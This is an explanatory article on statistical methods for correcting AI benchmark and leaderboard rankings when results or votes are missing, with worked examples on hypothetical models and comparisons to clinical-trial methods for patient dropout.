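On the 100-task benchmark, Model B attempted all 60 easy tasks and ten of the 40 hard ones. If its developer chose those ten at random, each hard task had a 25 percent chance of being attempted, so each hard result counts four times, for itself and for three skipped tasks. Each easy result counts once because B attempted every easy task. B solved 51 easy tasks and two hard ones, so its weighted score is (51 + 2 × 4) / (60 + 10 × 4), or 59 percent. Weighting therefore moves B from above Model A's 64 percent, with a listed score of 76 percent, to below it.

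The new order is only a best guess, because it depends heavily on ten results. If B could have solved 13 of the 40 hard tasks, it would have tied with A, yet a random ten of those tasks would still have included two or fewer successes 29 percent of the time. The correction also assumes that the developer chose the ten tasks at random. If the developer skipped only tasks that B would have failed, B's true score is 53 percent, and weighting overstates it by six points.

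Very small chances of attempting a task make weighted scores unstable, even when the analyst knows those chances exactly. If B had attempted a single hard task, that result would count forty times, and B would score 91 percent if it succeeded and 51 percent if it failed. Analysts often cap large weights to limit such swings. A cap of ten would narrow the range to between 73 and 87 percent but bring back most of the bias. If B had a 20 percent chance of solving the task, it would average about 76 percent under the cap, the misleading score that the weights were supposed to correct.

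### Filling in the blanks several times

Imputation fills the empty cells with predicted values. The simplest version gives each of B's thirty blanks 0.2, its success rate on the hard tasks it tried, which again produces a score of 59 percent. If the software then treats all 100 values as real results, it overstates the score's precision.

Multiple imputation avoids this by completing the grid several times. For each copy, the software draws a success rate that is plausible given two successes in ten tries, perhaps 12 percent or 30 percent. It then draws a success or a failure for every blank at that rate. Suppose five completed grids give B scores of 57, 63, 55, 60 and 60 percent. The final estimate is their average, 59 percent. Its uncertainty comes from a rule of Rubin's:

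total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × V

m is the number of completed grids, W is the average variance that would remain if each grid were real, and V is the variance between the grids' scores. If the score is meant to describe only these 100 tasks, a complete grid leaves no uncertainty, so W is zero. Here V is 9.5, so the standard error is √(1.2 × 9.5), or 3.4 points. With many more grids, the standard error would settle at about 4 points. Software that kept the success rate fixed at 20 percent would report only about 2 points, because it would ignore the uncertainty in a rate estimated from ten tasks.

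Imputation can also use other models' results. If those models did worse on the thirty tasks B skipped than on the ten it tried, the software can predict fewer successes for B on the skipped tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. But the software still estimates B's performance from the tasks B attempted. If B left the other tasks blank because it was failing them, the predictions will be too high in every copy of the grid.

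### Two chances to be right

Weighting requires a good estimate of the chance that a model attempts each task, and imputation requires a good estimate of the chance that it succeeds. A doubly robust method uses both. As Bang and Robins (2005) define the term in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, such a method reaches the right answer, with enough data, if at least one of the two sets of estimates is correct.

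One version begins with p_i, the predicted chance of success on task i, and adds a weighted correction wherever there is a real result:

score = average over all tasks of [p_i + (R_i / π_i) × (Y_i − p_i)]

Suppose the predictions for the easy tasks are right and the developer chose the ten hard tasks at random. An analyst could still assume that B's success rate on the hard tasks is 50 percent when it is really 20 percent, or use a weight of 2 for those tasks when it should be 4.

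| Predicted success rate on hard tasks | Weight on hard tasks | Score from predictions alone | Correction | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (right) | 4 (right) | 59% | 0 | 59% |
| 50% (wrong) | 4 (right) | 71% | −12 | 59% |
| 20% (right) | 2 (wrong) | 59% | 0 | 59% |
| 50% (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 71% | −6 | 65% |

In the second row, the analyst predicts five successes for B on the ten attempted tasks, but B has only two. That shortfall of three, multiplied by a weight of four, cancels the error in the predictions. In the third row there is no shortfall, so the wrong weight has no effect. The method fails only in the last row, where it ranks B above A.

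The protection covers mistakes in the two formulas, but it doesn't help if the recorded data don't show why results are missing. If B skipped the tasks it was failing, the first row still gives 59 percent instead of 53, even though both formulas fit the recorded data perfectly.

### Patients who switched drugs

One form of weighting adjusts for patients who leave a study partway through. *A Controlled Trial of Trimethoprim–Sulfamethoxazole or Aerosolized Pentamidine for Secondary Prophylaxis* (Hardy, Feinberg and colleagues, 1992) compared two drugs for preventing the return of a dangerous pneumonia in people with AIDS. Patients assigned to trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole, also known as Bactrim, went significantly longer before the pneumonia came back, but survival did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.32).

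In *Correcting for noncompliance and dependent censoring in an AIDS clinical trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) suspected that the comparison had hidden a real benefit of bactrim. Many patients had stopped their assigned drug or switched to the other one, which made the two groups' treatment more alike. Robins and Finkelstein therefore censored each patient from the first time they stopped or switched. Censoring alone could have introduced a new bias, since patients whose health was getting worse may have been more likely to change drugs. The researchers therefore used health measurements taken during the trial to give extra weight to the patients who remained, and found evidence that bactrim improved survival.

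The technique is inverse probability of censoring weighting. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, give the weight for a patient still on the assigned treatment at visit v:

weight = 1/(1 − p_1) × 1/(1 − p_2) × … × 1/(1 − p_v)

Each p is the chance that this patient, having stayed until the previous visit, would stop or switch at the next one. Analysts estimate it from the patient's record at the time. A patient in poor health who had a 50 percent chance of switching at each of two visits, but didn't switch, gets a weight of 4. A healthier patient who stayed despite a 10 percent chance each time gets 1.23. To keep the weights from growing too large, analysts often replace the 1 in each numerator with the average chance of staying. If that average is 80 percent, the two weights become 2.56 and 0.79.

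The method changes the estimand as well as the answer. It replaces a treatment policy strategy with a hypothetical one, estimating what would have happened if everyone had kept to their assigned drug.

Weighting also assumes that the record includes everything that affects both the decision to leave and the outcome, which no statistical test can confirm. If doctors moved patients to another drug because they looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the weights won't account for it. Xuan and colleagues simulated trials in which analysts adjusted for different sets of health measurements. Weighting did better than simple censoring in most of them, even when the analysis was imperfect. The exception was an unusual case in which two biases cancelled out, so removing only one could make the estimate worse.

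The same weights suit agent runs that a tester stops early. Suppose an agent starts 100 runs and solves 20 in the first hour. Of the other 80, the log shows progress in 40 and none in the remaining 40. To save money, the tester stops some of them:

| State after one hour | Runs | Allowed to continue | Solved in the second hour | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some progress | 40 | 30 | 12 | 1.33 |
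| No progress | 40 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

An unweighted estimate applies the overall success rate of the continuing runs, 13 in 40, to all 80 unfinished runs. That gives 26 more successes and a score of 46 percent. The weighted estimate gives 12 × 1.33 + 1 × 4, or 20 more successes, for a score of 40 percent. The weighted score is right if the tester used only the progress log to decide which runs to stop. If the tester also read the agent's code and stopped the runs that looked hopeless, 40 percent is still too high, because the stopped runs were less likely to succeed than continuing runs with the same logged progress.

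### Results that had no chance of being seen

If the tester had stopped all 40 runs that showed no progress, nobody would know how such runs end, and the formula would divide by zero. This would violate the positivity condition, which says that every kind of result must have had some chance of being observed.

Xuan and colleagues distinguish two ways a study can violate the assumption that every kind of patient has some chance of staying. In a small study, every patient of a certain kind may drop out by chance, which a larger study would fix. A rule can also make staying impossible, for instance if every patient whose disease passes a certain stage must change treatment. Leaderboards have both problems. Two active models that have not yet been compared on Arena may be compared later. A retired model has no chance of being compared with a newer one unless Arena brings it back, and a developer's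 withdrawn version has no chance of getting a public score.

Weighting also works poorly when some kinds of comparison have only a tiny chance of being observed. Suppose half of all questions are about coding, but only ten of the 1,000 votes between two models come from coding questions. To restore the balance, each coding vote must count 99 times as much as each other vote. The weighted win rate is then about as precise as one from 40 unweighted votes. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a review of medical methods, lists extreme weights as a drawback of censoring weights for the same reason.

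Where positivity fails, meaning some kinds of comparison had no chance of being recorded, the Bradley-Terry formula and imputation software still produce estimates for them. Those estimates come entirely from the assumed formula, and the recorded comparisons can't be used to check whether they are wrong.

### Models can't stand in for one another

A deeper difference is that a trial estimates an average over a whole group, while a leaderboard ranks individual models. When a patient leaves a trial, researchers can substitute a similar patient who stayed, because the calculation only has to get the group's average right. Ranking models requires knowing how each particular model would have done.

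Suppose five models had the same score on last year's tasks, and a site retired three of them for reasons unrelated to their quality. The other two score 60 and 70 percent on this year's tasks. Weighting gives 65 percent as a fair estimate of the average for all five. But a ranking depends on the differences between models' scores, and we can't use weighting to tell which retired model would have scored 58 percent and which 72.

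Imputation can at least give a particular model its own estimate, based on its old results and on how other models changed. In this example, all three retired models would get the same estimate, about 65 percent, with a wide margin of error. The two surviving models had identical scores last year and are now ten points apart, so similar old scores are little help in predicting the new order. The gaps near the top of most leaderboards are much smaller than ten points.

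If a leaderboard is compared to a drug trial, the models are like the drugs, and the tasks, prompts and runs are like the patients. One hard task can stand in for another if a developer sampled them at random, and one run of an agent can stand in for another run of the same agent. Retiring a model is like removing a drug from the trial, and reweighting the patients on other drugs can't show how well the removed drug would have worked. Frauen and colleagues draw the same parallel with medical studies, and their scores average over prompts for a fixed list of models.

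### Correcting the votes between models

Frauen and colleagues propose a method for voting leaderboards that is close to the doubly robust formula. For each prompt and pair of models, it uses estimates of the chance that somebody judges that pair on that prompt and the chance of each possible vote. If the site publishes the odds with which it draws pairs, an analyst can use those for the first estimate. Otherwise, software estimates that chance by comparing the pairs that users judged with a sample of pairs they didn't. It trains on one part of the data and makes its estimates for another, so that it doesn't predict votes it was trained on.

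The method then uses the predicted votes to score each model by average win rate, Bradley-Terry strength, or rank centrality, which is the share of time that voters would spend with each model if they kept switching according to their preferences. Where a real vote exists, the method adds a correction based on the gap between that vote and the prediction. The correction is larger for pairs that were unlikely to be judged and for pairs that matter more to the score.

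When weighting and imputation are combined to estimate average win rates, either accurate predicted votes or accurate knowledge of how the site chose the pairs is enough to correct for the missing comparisons. Bradley-Terry strengths are less protected because they are not simple sums of win rates. Large errors in the predicted votes leave some error in the strengths even if the analyst knows exactly how the site chose the pairs.

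Frauen and colleagues first tested the correction on simulated votes, where they knew the true scores. The smallest test used three models and 1,000 prompts, and they repeated it 100 times.

| Score | Error without correction | Error with correction | Intervals that contained the truth, without | Intervals that contained the truth, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average win rate | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
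| Bradley-Terry strength | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

The intervals should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, so the uncorrected ones were nearly useless. But the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions, because whether a pair was judged depended only on recorded facts about the prompt and the models, and every pair had at least a 5 percent chance of being judged.

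They also compared their general method with a version that assumes the Bradley-Terry formula is true. The restricted version was more accurate when the simulated votes followed the formula and less accurate when the votes included circular preferences. An analyst has to choose between the two methods without knowing whether the real votes follow the formula.

The real data covered 32,980 early Chatbot Arena prompts and 20 models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and each prompt had a vote on only one pair, so more than 99 percent of the possible comparisons were missing. The resulting rankings mostly agreed with the one the site's founders had published. The Bradley-Terry ranking differed from it more than the other two did, which shows that the choice of score can change the order even when the data stay the same. Without the correction, the intervals shrank to almost zero width. A second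 set of votes, 2,396 comparisons among six models, gave similar results.

This shows that the method can handle a real leaderboard and give believable margins of error. It doesn't show that the new order is more accurate, because nobody knows the true order. Every prompt in the data had a vote, so the method corrects for which pair a user saw but not for users who left without voting. The date of a prompt also determined which models a user could have seen, but the software had only the prompt's text and not its date. It could therefore adjust for differences between dates only if they showed up in the text.

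Frauen and colleagues write that if votes are not missing at random, the result can be "bias that cannot be removed by debiasing alone". They add that estimates can become unstable when some pairs have a very small chance of being judged. Their method also accepts predictions from an AI judge, and in the simulations a better judge reduced the error. A judge could supply predictions for pairs that no human has compared, but without human votes on those pairs, the correction can't fix the judge's mistakes about them.

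### Simulated gaps in a grid

Qu and colleagues tested how well software can recover the ranking of models from incomplete grids. The software uses a formula like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies it to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. It fits the formula only to the filled cells and estimates each question's difficulty from all the models that answered it, so it could correct for the hard tasks Model B skipped even if nobody had labelled them as hard.

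To test the effects of missing data, the researchers simulated 1,000 models and 1,000 questions, with 50 repetitions for each setting, and compared their own program with four others. They first deleted up to 80 percent of the grid's cells completely at random. Every program became less accurate as more cells were deleted. Four of the five were about equally accurate, and the fifth, py-irt, was clearly worse. The researchers' own program was up to 50 times faster than the others.

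In the second test, which the researchers describe as missing at random, the chance of a gap rose with a cell's row and column number. With half the grid missing, it would range from 27 percent in one corner to 73 percent in the opposite one. The results were much the same as before, which isn't surprising, because the researchers had assigned abilities and difficulties to the rows and columns at random, so gaps were unrelated to a model's ability or a question's difficulty. The test therefore doesn't cover models that skip difficult questions, where weighting or imputation would be most useful.

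The third test removed every model's wrong answers to randomly chosen questions, which made it as severe as it could be on those questions. About half of all answers in these simulations are wrong, so applying the test to a fifth of the questions would remove about a tenth of the grid. One established program, mirt, failed to produce any estimates, even in the milder versions, but the researchers' own program still put the models in nearly the right order.

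For the ranking, though, this test was mild, because it treated every model alike. Suppose two models answer 1,000 equally hard questions, and the stronger one gets 60 percent right on any group of them and the weaker one 50 percent. Somebody then hides wrong answers on 500 of the questions:

| Whose wrong answers are hidden | Stronger model's average | Weaker model's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
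| Nobody's | 60% | 50% |
| Both models' | 75% | 67% |
| Only the weaker model's | 60% | 67% |

Even a plain average keeps the two models in the right order when both are missing their wrong answers, but it puts the weaker model first when only that model's wrong answers are missing. The formula that Qu and colleagues use would also put the weaker model first, because the questions are equally hard and adjusting for difficulty changes nothing.

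## How different would the missing results have to be to change a ranking?

On the 100-task benchmark, Model B's score is about 59 percent if its developer chose the ten hard tasks at random, and 53 percent if B skipped only tasks it was failing. Both figures are below Model A's 64 percent, but an analyst can't confirm either assumption from the grid. The analyst can instead work out how many of the thirty skipped tasks B would have had to solve to overtake A, and then judge how believable that is.

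### What the record can't settle

Medical researchers need this approach because they can't tell from a trial's own data whether patients left for reasons linked to their outcomes. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for studies of how long something takes to happen. The original example was an animal exposed to several possible causes of death, but the argument applies equally to an AI agent.

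Imagine two clocks for each run. One goes off when the agent would solve the task if it never gave up, and the other when it would give up if it never found a solution. The record shows only the clock that goes off first. Tsiatis proved that, however the two clocks are related, a pair of unrelated clocks would produce exactly the same record. The rate of the unrelated solving clock is:

solving rate at time t = share of all runs solved per hour at time t / share of all runs still going at time t

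The same calculation for runs that end in giving up produces the distribution of times until a run gives up. A Kaplan-Meier curve uses rates calculated this way, so it fits the recorded data whether or not giving up is independent of when the run would have finished, as the method assumes.

An example from the paper, with time read as hours, shows how far off the curve can be. The chance that the solving clock lasts beyond t_1 hours and the giving-up clock beyond t_2 hours is:

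exp(−0.1 × t_1 − 0.2 × t_2 − 0.02 × t_1 × t_2)

Because of the last term, the agent tends to give up soonest on the tasks that would have taken it longest. If it never gave up, it would solve 63 percent of tasks within ten hours. The curve's estimate is 86 percent, and more runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. Tsiatis observed that researchers often inferred from a good fit that the causes of death were independent, but the proof shows that this inference is mistaken.

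Recorded characteristics of each case can sometimes make the answer recoverable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which this is possible for two common families of formulas, but the answer then depends on having chosen the right family.

Trial analysts therefore repeat the analysis under several assumptions, which is called a sensitivity analysis. *Reference-based sensitivity analysis via multiple imputation for longitudinal trials with protocol deviation* (Cro, Morris and colleagues, 2016) notes that a 2010 report by the US National Research Council said this "should be a mandatory component of reporting". *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) cites advice that the estimand should stay the same throughout. Switching from counting timeouts as failures to dropping them usually breaks this rule,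 because it changes what the score measures.

### Best and worst cases

The most cautious analysis assumes nothing about the missing results. B solved 53 tasks and left 30 blank, so its true score could be anywhere from 53 percent, if it would have failed all 30, to 83 percent, if it would have solved them all. A's 64 percent falls within that range, so the benchmark can't show which model is better without some assumption about the blanks.

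The distance between the two limits always equals the share of results that are missing. Let m be that share, s the model's score on the results we have, and u its unknown score on the rest:

true score = (1 − m) × s + m × u

As u goes from 0 to 1, the true score rises by exactly m. B is missing 30 percent of its results, so its range is 30 points wide, and a benchmark a hundred times larger with the same share missing wouldn't narrow it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) generalizes this to ratings from 1 to M, where the width is (M − 1) × m, and shows that the data alone can't justify a narrower range.

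Real benchmarks can have wide ranges too. The Terminal-Bench study described earlier set aside about 27 percent of trials because of infrastructure failures. If one agent had lost 27 percent of its trials and its rival none, the gap between them could lie anywhere in a 27-point range. The agent would be certain to beat a rival that passed half of a complete set only if it passed 69 percent of its remaining trials. If both agents had lost 27 percent, the range would be 54 points wide, but the gap would reach either end only if one agent would have passed every lost trial and the other would have failed every one.

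A worst-case analysis can overturn many results that are probably right. *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up* (Akl, Briel and colleagues, 2012) examined trials in five leading medical journals that had reported a statistically significant benefit or harm. Among trials that lost any patients, the median loss was only 6 percent. In 160 trials, the result was still significant when the researchers left out the lost patients. When they instead assumed that every lost patient in the treatment group had the bad outcome and no lost patient in the control group did, 58 percent of these results lost significance.

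Six percent can matter this much because the bad outcomes were often rare. The typical trial lost about one patient for every four who had the outcome being measured. Blanks on a leaderboard can be compared with a model's lead in a similar way. If A has complete results and B's blanks are counted as failures, A's place is safe in the worst case only if A's lead in solved tasks is larger than B's number of blanks. Here A leads by 11 tasks and B has 30 blanks. On a 500-task benchmark, a one-point lead is five tasks, so a rival with six blanks could be the better model.

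Akl and colleagues call the worst case "extreme and generally unrealistic", and also tried milder assumptions, in which the bad outcome was up to five times as common among lost patients as among the rest. Five was the highest ratio they had found in the literature, and came from HIV treatment programmes in Africa where a tracker went into the community to find out what had happened to patients who stopped coming. Depending on the ratios chosen for the two trial groups, between none and a third of the 160 results lost significance. A later review of 91 heart-disease trials, *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials*, found that 33 percent lost significance in the worst case, and 2 to 16 percent when the ratio was at most three.

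### The tipping point

A tipping-point analysis changes the assumption gradually until the conclusion changes. These are B's scores for different success rates on the thirty tasks it skipped:

| B's success rate on the skipped tasks | B's score | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 53% | A |
| 20%, as on the hard tasks it tried | 59% | A |
| 37% (11 of 30) | 64% | Level |
| 50% | 68% | B |
| 85%, as on the easy tasks | 78.5% | B |
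| 100% | 83% | B |

B ties if it would have solved 11 of the thirty. The method is now familiar to drug regulators. A seminar by PSI (2022), a society of statisticians in the drug industry, covered six public examples from US Food and Drug Administration reviews.

The calculation shows what would have to be true for B to draw level, but an analyst still has to judge whether it is true. Eleven would be one more than A solved among all forty hard tasks, and A also did better than B on the easy ones. B would therefore have to be unusually good at the tasks it skipped. If B stops when it is failing, which is the most obvious suspicion, the missing results would make A's lead larger. The missing results could favor B if long tasks were more likely to crash its server and B was good at them, but an analyst would want to see some sign of this in the logs.

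Chance is a more serious objection. Ten attempts are too few to rule out that B could have solved enough hard tasks to tie with A (see the section on weighting). A is probably better, but the evidence is not strong.

Akl and colleagues suggest judging assumptions about missing results by the reason each result is missing. Patients who moved away probably did better than patients whom the researchers excluded for failing to improve. Trials of ways to quit smoking usually assume that anyone who disappears is still smoking. On a leaderboard, assuming failure makes more sense for a run that the agent abandoned than for one lost to a login error.

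### Three ways to describe the blanks

Statisticians have several standard ways to write down an assumption about missing results. These ways differ in what the analyst must specify, and some assumptions are easier to judge in one form than in another.

A selection model specifies how the chance of a blank depends on the result:

P(result and blank) = P(result) × P(blank, given the result)

To tie with A, B would have to be able to solve 13 of the 40 hard tasks. It solved two, so it would have skipped 11 of the 13 it could solve, or 85 percent. It would also have skipped 19 of the 27 it couldn't solve, or 70 percent. So B ties with A only if it was more likely to skip a task it could solve than one it couldn't, which would be strange behaviour for an agent.

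Selection models also suit the missing votes on Arena. Model X's lead of G rating points over model Y disappears entirely if people who prefer X are this many times as likely to vote as people who prefer Y:

10^(G / 400)

If one model's supporters vote 1.012 times as often as the other's, a difference of just over 1 percent, that would be enough to account for a two-point lead. A ten-point lead would require a difference of 6 percent, and a 100-point lead a difference of 78 percent. Supporters of a livelier model could plausibly vote 6 percent more often, but a 78 percent difference is hard to believe. Large gaps on Arena are therefore much safer from this problem than small ones, regardless of the number of votes.

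Researchers in economics and education often assume a formula for both results and blanks, then use the data to estimate the link between them. Robitzsch's most flexible method for PISA does this. Its good fit depends partly on the assumed formula, by Tsiatis's logic, and Chen and colleagues warn that such formulas may be wrong.

A pattern-mixture model starts from the other end and specifies how the missing results differ from the observed ones:

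P(result and blank) = P(blank) × P(result, given that it is blank)

The usual version, explained in *A four-step strategy for handling missing outcome data in randomised trials*, takes the results expected if the data were missing at random and adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called a shift. For B, the expected success rate is 20 percent and the tipping point is a shift of about 17 percentage points. The milder assumptions that Akl and colleagues tested are similar, but they multiply the rate of bad outcomes instead of adding to it.

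When two models both have blanks, each needs its own shift:

change in A's lead = m_A × shift_A − m_B × shift_B

If both models are missing 27 percent of their results, shifting the missing results by the same amount for both leaves the gap unchanged. The two shifts would have to differ by 18.5 points to erase a five-point lead. An analyst who knew that both models had lost trials to the same unreliable provider might reasonably dismiss a difference that large.

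It is hard to choose a believable shift. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* found nine trials that had used one, and only two gave any justification for its size. Researchers can ask doctors what shift they would expect, but *Information‐anchored sensitivity analysis* notes that this is controversial, and difficult when patients have several missing readings. If researchers report the tipping point instead, they don't need to settle on one shift in advance, because readers can compare the tipping point with the shifts they find believable.

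A shared-parameter model assumes that something unrecorded affects both the result and the chance of a blank. Once that hidden factor is fixed, the two are unrelated. Suppose that, of the forty hard tasks, ten are of a type B can handle and thirty are not, and nobody has labelled them:

| Type of hard task | Tasks | Attempted | Success rate | Expected successes among skipped tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
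| B can handle | 10 | 4 | 50% | 3 |
| B can't handle | 30 | 6 | 0% | 0 |

Under this account, B would succeed in two of ten attempts, as in its record, and its true score would be 56 percent. B avoids most of the tasks it can't handle, but within each type it skips tasks regardless of whether it would have solved them. The analyst can't tell from B's record alone how many tasks belong to each type, so they have to assume the split or estimate it from other models' results.

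The formula that Qu and colleagues use for benchmark questions could be extended in this way. In its simplest form, the chance that model i gets question j right is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(a_j × θ_i + b_j)))

θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is how easy the question is, and a_j is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A shared-parameter version would add a formula for the chance of answering that also contained θ_i, so that the blanks would help to estimate ability. School testing already has a version of this, in which a pupil's general willingness to answer is linked to ability. Robitzsch's comparison suggests that willingness and ability together did not fully explain why pupils left a question blank, since simply counting blanks as wrong usually fitted better.

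### Borrowing results from another group

In reference-based imputation, the analyst assumes that patients who left went on to do as well as some other group in the trial, and so doesn't have to choose a number. Cro and colleagues apply it to a 12-week trial of budesonide, an inhaled asthma drug, comparing 91 patients on the lowest dose with 92 on placebo. The outcome was how many litres of air a patient could breathe out in one second. In the drug group, 79 percent of patients stayed to the end, compared with 41 percent in the placebo group.

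| Assumption about patients who left | Benefit of the drug | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 0.239 litres | 0.017 |
| They continued like similar patients in their own group | 0.323 litres | 0.002 |
| Each group kept its average from the time they left | 0.296 litres | 0.003 |
| Drug patients switched to doing as well as the placebo group | 0.226 litres | 0.029 |
| Placebo patients switched to doing as well as the drug group | 0.128 litres | 0.181 |

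The benefit remains significant when patients who left the drug group are assigned results like those of patients on placebo, which is a severe test of the drug. It disappears when patients who left the placebo group are assumed to have done as well after leaving as the drug group. The second assumption has a larger effect because more patients left the placebo group, and they tended to have worse lungs. Cro and colleagues also tried four gentler assumptions, including one in which patients started from their own level and then changed at the other group's pace. The benefit stayed significant in all four.

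To decide between the last two rows of the table, we need to know what patients did after leaving. If many placebo patients got an effective inhaler from their doctor, the last row may be close to what happened. It would then show that people who start on placebo can catch up by getting treatment, not that the drug is useless.

The natural reference for Model B is A. If B had done exactly as well as A on every task it skipped, it would have gained at most ten tasks, because A solved only ten hard tasks in total. That would bring B to at most 63 percent, still below A. Whenever one model leads on the tasks both attempted, filling the other model's blanks with the leader's results can reduce the percentage gap but can't reverse the order.

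A site could do something similar for a retired model by using a related model that stayed in service as a reference. If the related model's rating fell 15 points as the questions changed, the site would subtract 15 points from the retired model's rating. Repeating this with several related models would show how much the retired model's rank depends on the choice of reference.

### Removing a handful of votes

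Another way to test a ranking is to remove data instead of imagining more of it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003 percent) changed which version of GPT-4 ranked first. Removing three changed the top five.

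Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers start with the pair of models closest in score and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. They remove the votes that contribute most, recalculate all the ratings, and check whether the order has changed. If not, they move on to the next pair. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

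Removing an upset changes a rating more than removing an expected result. If a model has a 95 percent chance of winning a battle, a loss differs from the prediction by 0.95 and a win by 0.05, so removing the loss moves the rating about 19 times as far. Both votes removed from Chatbot Arena were upsets in which the second-placed GPT-4 version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. But for a model with 5,000 battles, removing two such losses would raise its rating by only about a third of a point, so the change in ranking mainly shows that the top two models were almost exactly tied.

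The other leaderboards needed more removals:

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
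| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most robust. Huang and colleagues think its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges probably explain the difference. But it also compares only six models, so its top two may have been further apart. Basketball results support the second explanation. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team, and game results don't depend on voters.

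Arena's official ranks let models share a place when their intervals overlapped. Under that rule, changing the set of models in first place on Chatbot Arena required removing 29 votes instead of two. On Webdev Arena it took 160 instead of 18.

The study is a good test for near-ties, but it doesn't describe how votes go missing. Users who close the window don't know which votes would matter most to the ranking. When Huang and colleagues removed 1 percent of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, about 575 at a time, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards, it never changed. Real losses are probably neither random nor chosen to do the most damage. There may be far more than two missing votes, and a slight bias across millions of them could move a rating much further than removing a few upsets would. A leaderboard could therefore pass the removal test comfortably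 and still be wrong.

### Using AI to narrow the range

Missing results often leave traces. An agent that gives up may leave a log of what it tried, and a user who doesn't vote still leaves a conversation behind. Chen and colleagues use an AI model to read such traces and combine its assessments with the known results to narrow the range of possible scores. The assessments don't have to be accurate. They only have to satisfy one condition:

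P(blank, given the true result and the AI's assessment) = P(blank, given the true result)

Once we know how a run would have ended, the AI's assessment should not help us predict whether the result is missing. This condition can also take into account recorded facts, such as a task's difficulty. Chen and colleagues call an assessment that meets it a weak shadow variable.

Take the larger version of the benchmark, with 4,000 hard tasks. B finished 1,000 of them and solved 200, and it left a partial log for each of the 3,000 it abandoned. An AI model reads the early part of every log and marks some runs as promising. It marks 80 percent of the runs that B went on to solve and 30 percent of those it failed. Among the abandoned runs, it marks 35 percent. If q is the share of abandoned runs that B would have solved, then:

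0.8 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.35

This gives q = 10 percent, so B's overall score is 56 percent. The AI model made many mistakes, but the calculation accounts for them using the error rate in the finished runs.

When a run can have more than two possible results, a yes-or-no assessment usually leaves a range of possible average marks. Suppose the benchmark gives half marks for partial solutions, and the AI model labels half of those runs as promising. The average mark on the abandoned runs could then be anywhere from 10 to 12.5 percent, which is much narrower than the range of 0 to 100 percent without the assessments.

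The answer depends on the condition, which the observed data can't test directly. B's abandoned logs might look messier, and the AI model might mark only 60 percent of the runs B would have solved and 20 percent of those it would have failed. The same 35 percent marking rate would then mean that B would have solved 37.5 percent of the abandoned tasks, putting it just ahead of A.

Chen and colleagues therefore include a sensitivity analysis. Among cases with the same true result, they let the odds of a blank for those with a particular assessment differ from the group's overall odds by up to a chosen factor. At a factor of 1 the condition holds exactly, and larger factors widen the range. In this example, B can tie A once the factor reaches about 1.7. Someone familiar with B's logs could judge whether a factor that large is likely.

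They tested the method on partly simulated data based on real customer-service conversations, to estimate average satisfaction when some customers leave no rating. With the AI assessments, the ranges were about 89 percent narrower, and their midpoints had about 41 percent less error than estimates from older methods for data missing not at random. Given a customer's true rating, the assessments added little or nothing to predictions of whether that customer would respond. That is encouraging, but the evidence covers only customer service, not chatbots or agents.

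On Arena, an AI judge could pick the better answer in every battle, including those without a vote. The condition would then be that, among users who prefer X, the judge's choice is unrelated to whether they vote. This could easily fail, because a striking answer might make the judge more likely to pick it and users more likely to vote. Chen and colleagues advise asking the AI model about the quality of the work, such as whether it completed the task, and withholding information about what kind of person the user is. More information might improve the model's guesses but would make the condition less believable.

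AI judges need to be checked against known results, however many are used. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if nobody has measured how often the judges are right, their labels are compatible with any true rate from 0 to 100 percent, even when the judges agree. Models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Knowing only a minimum accuracy helps, but less than knowing the exact rates. Suppose the AI model marks at least 80 percent of B's would-be successes as promising and at most 30 percent of its would-be failures. If it marks 35 percent of the abandoned runs, B would have solved between 7 and 44 percent of them. B's score would then be between 55 and 66 percent, which is a much narrower range than 53 to 83 but still includes A's 64.

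## Which testing and reporting rules prevent missing results?

Every correction for missing results relies on an assumption that the recorded data can't confirm. For this reason, the US National Research Council's expert panel report, *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), prioritizes preventing missing data over adjusting for it in the analysis. Several of its 18 recommendations would apply to leaderboards with almost no changes.

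Even when many patients in a trial stop taking the drug, the panel sees little reason for many results to be missing, because researchers can keep measuring them. Benchmarks can do the same by grading whatever an agent leaves behind when it times out or gives up, as InfraBench does.

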